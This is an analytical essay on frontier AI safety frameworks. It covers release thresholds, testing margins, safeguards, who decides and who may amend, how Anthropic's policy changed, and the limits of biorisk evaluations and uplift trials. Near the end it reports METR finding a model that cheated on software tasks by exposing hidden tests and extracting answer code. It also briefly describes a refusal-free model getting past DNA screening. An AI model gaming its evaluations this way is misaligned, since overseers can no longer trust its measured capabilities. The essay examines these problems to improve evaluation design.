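How much a developer gains from a rule depends on how hard the rule is to change. Companies use the word "commitment" for statements of very different strength.

| Statement | Example | Who can change it | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We expect our next model to reach the threshold." | The forecaster, whenever new evidence arrives | Almost none, since a forecast promises no action |
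| Intention | "We mean to delay the launch if it does." | Whoever holds it, at any time | Some embarrassment, if it was public |
| Revisable policy | "Our published policy requires a delay." | The company, through its own procedure | Time, an explanation and some loss of trust |
| Binding commitment | "A contract or law requires a delay." | The company only with the other party's consent, or lawmakers | Damages or penalties for a breach, or the effort of changing the law |

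Schelling explains why a policy is much weaker than a commitment. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so a promise to oneself is never legally binding. Most frontier safety frameworks have the same weakness, because the company can rewrite them without the consent of the public, who may rely on them. California's SB 53 makes them somewhat firmer by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

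Reputation can partly replace law. In Barro's example, a government that defaults on its debts will find it harder to borrow again. But the more heavily a policymaker discounts the future, the less reputation restrains it. A developer that believes the next year will decide who leads the industry may care little whether people trust it in five years. Laws can fail too. Barro notes that in 1933 the US Gold Standard Act protected neither people who held gold nor contracts that promised payment in it.

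### The case for waiting

A developer has to write its rule when it knows least. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) contrasts AI with nuclear power, where regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. For AI and biological weapons, nobody can say with confidence which kinds of attacker a model would help, with which weapons or by how much. Karnofsky accepts that well-founded answers may not come until models that clearly pose the danger exist. A premature rule could block useful products and still fail to prevent the harm.

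The rule may also address the wrong danger, since the abilities that worry researchers today may matter less than one nobody has thought of. Karnofsky replies that different dangers often call for the same protection. If a company secures its model's weights because it fears bioterrorists, it also protects them from thieves with other plans. This argument is convincing for security but less so for testing, because a test of biological knowledge will not reveal an ability that no one has thought to measure.

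Karnofsky largely agrees with the critics about gradual harms. He thinks noticing and reacting may work better than promising a response in advance when a risk builds up through many small incidents. For example, if people slowly come to depend on chatbots for companionship, there may be no single release at which a developer should have stopped.

The remaining argument for waiting is that the science will improve. Some people conclude that companies should stop developing AI until it does, and others that governments should hold off on regulation. Karnofsky objects to both because risk management in other industries took decades to mature. He thinks developers should treat their rules like their products, publishing an early version, using it and correcting what goes wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described their first frameworks as preliminary. Critics called the frameworks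 vague, but Karnofsky thinks the realistic alternative was no rules until the risks became clearer. Using imperfect rules may also be the fastest way to gather evidence for better ones.

This method suits companies better than governments, because every change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests that lawmakers might require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to developers. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

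Karnofsky's case for frequent revision is hard to reconcile with the case for committing in advance, because a rule that managers can rewrite in launch week doesn't protect against that week's pressures. In December 2024 he complained that companies had published few revisions. They have published many since, but some weakened or dropped promises to pause, and Karnofsky himself defended Anthropic's loosening of its policy in 2026. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company revised its policy because it learned something or because it found the policy inconvenient.

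The conflict is smaller if developers revise their rules between models but not while testing one. Scientists do something similar when they run a pilot study, improve their method and then register the plan for the main experiment. A developer could also have any loosening of the rules take effect only with the next model. Schelling notes that legislatures similarly guard against impulsive decisions by requiring two readings of a bill.

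### When later judgement is good enough

The invented example used earlier to value a test can also show how good later judgement has to be. Out of 1,000 models, the test flagged 140, of which 45 were dangerous and 95 harmless. Under a fixed rule, all 140 get safeguards and bring in 10 each. Suppose that managers instead review every flagged model and release without safeguards those they believe are harmless.

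Each harmless model the managers clear brings in 20 instead of 10, so clearing all 95 and no dangerous ones gains 950. Each dangerous model they clear loses 1,000 instead of bringing in 10, a difference of 1,010, so clearing just one of the 45 outweighs that gain. To beat the rule, the managers have to be about 48 times as likely to clear a harmless flagged model as a dangerous one. If the developer can switch the model off quickly, so that a dangerous release loses only 100, the required ratio falls to about five.

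The case for a fixed rule is strongest when a mistaken release would do great harm or be impossible to reverse, and when the people judging the results have a stake in the launch. The developer must also be able to describe the danger beforehand and test for it. Deciding after the results are known is better for minor mistakes, slow harms and dangers that nobody foresaw.

A developer worried only about bias could instead give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from the launch. That person could use all the latest evidence, as the monitoring board of a medical trial does. But without a rule, engineers wouldn't know in advance which safeguards that person would require, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the decision was strict or lenient.

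## Writing the rule: threshold, test, margin and response

A developer that decides its response in advance needs a precisely worded rule, because loose wording may leave managers in launch week almost as free as if they had no rule. The drafter has to name the harm, the people who might cause it, and the capability that would let them. The drafter also has to specify what evidence will count, how wide a margin to keep, which safeguards are required, what the developer will do if they aren't ready, who decides, and who can change the rule.

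In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky worked through an example about the risk that a model will help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons. He wanted it to be clearer than a company's own policy and free of the commercial and legal concerns that shape such policies.

### The harm and the actor

Someone with the right training could make some of these weapons on a modest budget and without rare materials, although experts disagree about how easy the biological ones are. Most would-be attackers lack the know-how. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and adds that the true number may be lower. Few of them want to kill anyone. But a model that could advise as well as an expert would give that help to anyone with access to it. The harm in this example is a large increase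 in possible attackers, even if nobody invents a new weapon.

Karnofsky then describes the attacker, who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise or experience. Testers can use this description to decide whom to recruit, and engineers can use it to decide what kind of attacker the safeguards must stop. If the drafter had a state weapons programme in mind instead, a model would need much more advanced knowledge to make a difference, and filters that stop an amateur might not be enough.

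Only some harms need a rule of this kind. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. The threat should also require protections that are hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. Large-scale fraud may fail the damage test, since banks could improve their detection after the first incidents and prevent most of the losses.

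OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a capability must meet to get the company's closest tracking. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible path from it to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it with the tools of about 2021.

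OpenAI's earlier framework had a threshold for content that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in this way in 2025 because it judged that the risks didn't fit these criteria. It thought many of them needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI. Persuasion is also among Karnofsky's six candidate thresholds, and Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

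### The capability

A model reaches Karnofsky's threshold if its interactive advice can give the attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He does not define "catastrophically", but mentions Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

Testing for a 10% chance of success would be expensive even under ideal conditions. Suppose researchers could safely give each volunteer $50,000, six months and the model. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of all *n* volunteers failing would be 0.9ⁿ. With 20 volunteers, that is 12%, so a trial with no successes would be only weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%. Getting the figure below 5% would take 29 volunteers. Their budgets alone would total $1.45 million, and the researchers would still need a control group.

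Companies usually describe this capability as uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the baseline, which is what people are assumed to have without the model. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its threshold on novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

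A fixed baseline lets a developer detect risk that accumulates across successive models. If the developer instead measured each new model against the best one already on the market, it might find only a small improvement every time. Over many releases, those improvements could turn amateurs into capable attackers without any single model crossing the threshold.

The amount of help is harder to specify. Karnofsky complained in 2024 that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" left testers too much room for interpretation. This did little harm while models failed easy tests, because they were far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models pass those tests, people who interpret "meaningful" differently can disagree about whether the same results justify release. OpenAI's current wording, "meaningful counterfactual assistance", has a clearer baseline but still leaves "meaningful"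 open to interpretation.

### The evidence and the margin

Since nobody can run the ideal experiment, Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment lists substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a pathogen that can't spread between people. An expert could play the part of a future model and advise volunteers over Slack. This would show where advice helps most and provide questions for automated tests. The cheapest method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

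These substitutes are easier than making a weapon, so a poor result is stronger evidence than a good one. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that answers them all might still be unable to guide an amateur through months of failed experiments.

Karnofsky therefore suggests pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run and use for a decision. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold, because no practical test could settle the question. A test that is easier to run is still useful if a model that fails it has no hope of passing the limit eval. A drafter could write the limit eval into the rule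 and let staff replace the easier tests as models improve.

The rule also needs a margin between the test result that triggers the response and the capability the developer fears. Developers test only at intervals, and users may later find ways to get more out of a model than testers did.

Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes in his primer, aimed to make this margin between the alarm and the feared level a sixfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic tested after each fourfold increase in effective compute.

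Suppose the feared level is 60 units and the alarm is set at 10. A model at 9.9 passes, but it is tested again by the time it reaches 39.6, four times that level. The alarm then sounds at about two-thirds of the feared level. If the alarm were set at 60 instead, a model could pass at 59 and reach 236 before the next test. The margin has to be wider than the interval between tests, or a model can pass one test and exceed the feared level before the next.

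Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which are designed to warn it if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. It doesn't publish a multiple like Anthropic's. If a model sets off the alert but Google DeepMind judges that it is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. The change could rightly correct a threshold that was too sensitive, but reconsidering thresholds only after a model sets them off introduces the bias that preregistration is supposed to prevent.

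OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It treats the capabilities testers find in a model as the minimum that users could find. But the final judgement is based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't determine the outcome.

### The safeguards, and what happens if they aren't ready

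Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer whose model has the dangerous capability can deploy the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined attacker from getting weapons advice from it. The developer can store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it can't meet these conditions, it shouldn't deploy or even store the model until it can.

The storage condition affects training too. A developer that waits until the model is finished may already have weights it promised not to keep. Karnofsky expects that the developer would have to pause development when warning signs appeared. The condition covers only terrorists, though, and a foreign intelligence service is far more capable of stealing weights. Karnofsky hopes that commitments of this kind will eventually push companies towards security that can resist such services.

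Both conditions describe results and leave the methods to the developer, so engineers can adopt better methods without changing the rule. To check the first condition, a red team, perhaps from outside the company, could try to get the advice and approve the safeguards only if it failed. For the second, the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of attacker. Someone still has to decide what "reliably" and "highly unlikely" mean.

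OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, since it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version better organised than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does tell its staff to choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach, but they make these choices separately for each deployment. A firmer rule might require ten specialists to spend 100 hours each trying to get weapons advice from the model, and allow release only if all ten failed.

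A developer that publishes a model's weights can't meet Karnofsky's first condition with today's methods. But he doesn't say that every such rule should forbid open release. Open models have large benefits, and he thinks some risks may be serious enough to justify protecting a hosted model but not to justify giving up those benefits.

A rule that orders a pause should specify which work stops and when it can resume. OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, that clause would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified these measures, but the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

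In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused a significant number of research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards this required.

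OpenAI had not defined "further development" in the framework. The phrase could cover all work on Astra or only work that makes it more capable. Some work has to continue during a halt, because engineers can't build safeguards for a model or find out how dangerous it is without running it. A drafter can avoid the ambiguity by listing the permitted work in advance.

### Who decides and who may amend

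At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group, but the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so an executive who wants to launch a model can also approve a change to the rule blocking it, unless the board steps in.

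Anthropic separates these powers somewhat more. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could still revise the policy in the week it launches a model.

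In its framework, Google DeepMind gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't say who that is, so an outsider couldn't check whether the right person had approved a release.

The table below compares the three companies' published rules. OpenAI's entries come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements, but when announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

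| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: help for experts with a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can complete the whole process with lab equipment | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
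| Threshold for cyberattacks | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this across many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Threshold for automated AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | First level: substantially speeds up AI progress. Second level: can replace any Google team working to improve AI |
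| Required safeguards | Current protections or better for weapons; named projects on security, logging and testing for automated research | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse or misbehaviour where relevant. Critical: further safeguards during development | A recommended level of security, or another level that Google judges adequate; deployment safeguards backed by a safety case |
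| Promise to pause | Only in certain competitive situations | Release waits at High; development halts at Critical | Release waits until the remaining risk is acceptable; no separate promise to halt development |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Unnamed corporate governance bodies review them |

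Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though it released Fable 5 with strong safeguards against them. It has therefore published no level of cyber capability at which it must apply those safeguards to its next model.

Google DeepMind leaves much of its response undecided. It may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a dangerous level, because it can't always predict which ones will suit future models. This is reasonable for technical details, but it makes it harder for engineers to plan. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe. These levels call for proportionate safeguards.

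All twelve of the frameworks that METR compared in 2025 included a policy on how the company could change its framework. But only nine covered how often to test models, and only seven covered elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

### What happened to Anthropic's precise rules

Anthropic has published a changelog with its policy since 2023, so readers can follow how its numbers changed. The largest early revision was version 2.0, in October 2024.

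The first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its best tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical.

The new method was stricter in one respect. A model can pass a fixed list of tests because the list left something out. Under the later version 2.2, which kept the new method, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could make the case that the model was far enough away, so uncertainty counted against the model. But Anthropic made and judged that case after seeing the results, which gave up the protection that preregistration offers.

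Anthropic also dropped its sixfold margin and a requirement to use 1% of compute for elicitation. Testers now had to match the effort that potential attackers would make and informally estimate how further training and research would improve the model's results. Anthropic said it made these changes because specific methods go out of date and the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin.

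Both reasons are plausible. The 1% figure could have been too low for some attackers and wasteful for others, and the sixfold margin assumed that Anthropic could translate a test score into an amount of effective compute. But an outsider with access to the records could have checked whether Anthropic had spent 1% much more easily than they could check whether testers matched an imagined attacker. Anthropic also kept its fourfold testing interval, so a model could cross the danger level between tests if the informal margin turned out to be smaller than fourfold.

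In the third change, Anthropic began requiring a full assessment after six months of improvements made since training, rather than three. It had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test frequently when they could have been running more thorough tests or improving their methods. The old rule may therefore have produced worse evidence. The drawback of the new one is that a model whose abilities grow through better tools or further training can go twice as long without a full assessment.

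One revision changed the required response rather than replacing a number with a judgement. Version 1.0 had required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In version 2.0, this ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the level of ability it first chose didn't require the stronger safeguards.

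In March 2025, Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It said the promise added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities didn't arrive in neat groups. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic still had to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. But it could now put off writing the next set of tests until much closer to when it needed them, when commercial pressure is likely to be greater.

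In May 2025, Anthropic changed the security standard for models at its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that attackers were more likely to gain access to an unprotected model through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets past a model's refusals in general. Under Karnofsky's storage condition, Anthropic would also have to show that such an employee was highly unlikely to pass the weights to terrorists.

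Earlier versions attached required controls to safety levels. For future capabilities, Version 3.0 (February 2026) instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid and said it couldn't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards would be needed. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone.

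The main weakness of this approach, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Anthropic would prefer to have outside bodies judge the arguments. Until such bodies exist, the complaint about OpenAI's undefined level of assurance applies here too. With a list of controls, even an outdated one, an outsider can at least see whether a company has installed them.

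Even a precise definition can be difficult to keep, as the threshold for automated AI research shows. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The current threshold is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A separate threshold covers models that could do serious harm by sabotaging the work people rely on them for.

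Automated research also counts as having arrived if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of progress in one. If developers normally get a ninefold improvement each year, from three times as much computing power used three times as efficiently, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9).

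Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 to match its intentions more closely, and again in July after further problems came up in discussion. The July revision addressed a case where AI tools make a large difference but overall progress doesn't speed up. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them, the tools have doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress make ninefold. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, because it argued that the trend might well continue at the same pace.

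This reading fits Anthropic's stated purpose, but it allows AI to supply half of the company's progress without crossing the threshold. If whatever had been slowing the other half then went away, progress could accelerate with little warning. The wording also affects other parts of the policy, because Anthropic uses the same threshold to define "highly capable" models. For these models, it must seek outside review if it heavily redacts its risk report, and its remaining promises to delay apply. Anthropic acknowledges that it might be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

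## Testing the model in time for the decision

A developer needs its test results before the launch date, but the most convincing tests take the longest, so it makes sense to start with quick tests that might settle the question and run slower ones only if the quick ones don't. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, divides the work into two stages. Assessors first use four kinds of test to find out what the model can do, and then judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

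| Test | Rough time needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets marked by computer | Hours or days | Whether the model lacks the knowledge to be dangerous |
| Tasks with many steps | Days or weeks | Whether the model can do parts of the work by itself |
| Questioning by experts | Days or weeks | Abilities and weaknesses that nobody wrote a test for |
| Trials with human volunteers | Months | Whether people succeed more often with the model than without it |

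These times don't include designing the test, which can take much longer.

### From quick tests to slow ones

A question set of this kind is called a benchmark. Once a benchmark exists, a developer can run it on every new version of a model and compare the scores with those of earlier models and human experts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that benchmarks made up around 40% of the biological-risk tests that Anthropic described in the reports published with its models. The share was about 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind.

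If a model scores low, testers can stop there, but the best models no longer score low. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a model that OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations that June. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures models' biological abilities, gave the model four sets of difficult questions, and it beat every human expert's score on all four. One set covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. The model scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points more than OpenAI's previous flagship.

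A multiple-choice test, the cheapest kind, can't rule out danger in a model like this, and a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can sometimes answer such questions by taking shortcuts. A model may also have seen the questions during training, so Anthropic recommends new and varied test data, according to Business Standard.

Tasks with many steps are closer to real work than exam questions are. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and on average its versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance. Other tasks involved designing proteins and writing code to run a laboratory robot. Results on such tasks can be harder to interpret than exam scores. SecureBio (2026) called the earlier GPT-5.5's performance on them strong but less conclusive than its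 performance on the question sets.

Experts can also question a model by hand and follow up on its answers. SecureBio's biologists concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol gave meaningful help to experts on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, though a person still had to supply judgement and perspective. Specialists often call this open-ended probing red-teaming, a term they also use for attacks on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that its results depend on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing may therefore have missed something the model can do.

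Outside testers often have only a short time to run all three kinds of test. SecureBio, for example, had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

### Why a failed task proves little

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring the ability out. Refusals are the simplest case of the second. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening software DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version intended for launch refused, so testing it alone would have revealed nothing about whether the model could do this. A version without refusals found a way past one commercial screening program on the large majority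 of attempts, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a criminal.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model can write a working cyberattack in 2% of its attempts. If testers give it ten attempts, there is an 82% chance that all ten fail. An attacker who made 100 attempts, and could tell when one had worked, would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Testers can correct for this if they know how many attempts an attacker could make, but in many dangerous tasks it is hard to tell whether an attempt has worked. Someone growing a virus, for example, may wait days to find out that the model's advice was wrong.

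The software around the model can affect the result just as much. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with basic software, and 95% with software that helps it keep track of what it has already tried. If a release rule set its threshold at 80%, the model would cross it only with the second kind of software.

A fair comparison between models requires the same set-up for all of them, because otherwise the software may account for differences in their results. But testers who base a safety decision on such a comparison may underestimate what users could do with better software.

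They also have to allow for set-ups that don't exist yet, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A model that failed every test in January may pass some in June without being retrained from scratch. On a hosted service, the developer can test each upgrade before customers get it. With open weights, other people can make the upgrades, and the developer may never hear of them.

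Further training can change a model in ways the original tests don't detect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A developer that reran only its benchmarks after such an update could miss the problem.

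### Evidence that arrived after the models had changed

Most rules on biological weapons depend on whether the model would help an amateur succeed. Uplift trials with human volunteers come closest to measuring this, but they are the slowest tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

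The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone had the same five tasks, which together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind commonly used in research, and measuring RNA.

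The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was safety training and a short course on using AI. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the researchers registered beforehand, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

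Other results were more favourable to AI. In the group with AI, 69% grew cells successfully, against 55% in the other group, and they typically did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a success rate more than two and a half times as high. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

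The trial's result is imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The 5.2% success rate is also less reassuring than it sounds when compared with Karnofsky's proposed threshold, a 10% chance that an amateur attacker succeeds. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, a group of 77 would still have four or fewer successes about 11% of the time. But an attacker would be less likely to complete a whole weapon project than a volunteer would be to complete the three core tasks. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work.

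However, many volunteers didn't get everything they could from the models. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users, or better software, might have achieved more. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

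Even so, the trial showed, as no benchmark could, that models that outperformed experts on written questions gave novices at most a modest advantage at the laboratory bench. Forecasters had expected 12% of the group without AI to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. Researchers can use the measured figure as a baseline when deciding how large a future trial should be.

But the findings came too late for any decision about the models tested. The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. The volunteers began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, among others. They got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By March 2026, Anthropic was publishing a report on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer deciding on a new model that spring could learn from the trial how far benchmark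 results had diverged from laboratory results in mid-2025, but not whether the gap was still as large.

A developer could run trials continually, independently of its launches. The GovAI post recommends one every six months, and says that a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can organise such a study, is a bigger obstacle than money. Each trial's results would still apply to models that were about to be replaced.

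SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that trials would be the strongest evidence, but defends cheaper tests against the complaint that they don't measure what holds real attackers back. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests recording in detail how volunteers use a model during a trial. If the model fails to warn them about a common mistake, researchers can look for benchmark questions about that mistake and check whether scores on them predict success in the lab.

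Questions that predict the uplift measured in a trial could replace the trial for the next model. Götting calls them "correlates of uplift", and a developer could run them in the days before a launch. But confirming the connection would take several trials with different models. A correlation that holds for one generation of models might fail for the next, for example if developers train later models on similar questions.

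### One test, three answers

Quick tests also have problems when models find ways around them. METR tests models on more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how often a model finishes each task and uses this to estimate the model's "time horizon", the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%.

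METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was imprecise but usable. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was low enough to support METR's judgement that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and operating beyond human control.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test, or uses methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. For one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to mark its answer. For another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

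The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each method can be defended. Counting cheating as failure credits the model only for problems it solved as intended, but it means assuming the model couldn't have solved the problems it cheated on any other way. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that assumption, but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. This is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives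 the model credit for software it never wrote, but breaking into the marking system to find a hidden answer also takes skill, and someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know the model can do it.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of the three methods would have triggered a release rule with a 50-hour threshold. The rule's drafter would have needed to decide before the test how to count cheating, or managers could have chosen the figure that suited the launch.

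METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This was probably the best inference available. But an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, and one purpose of testing is to detect such models.

### Models that recognise a test

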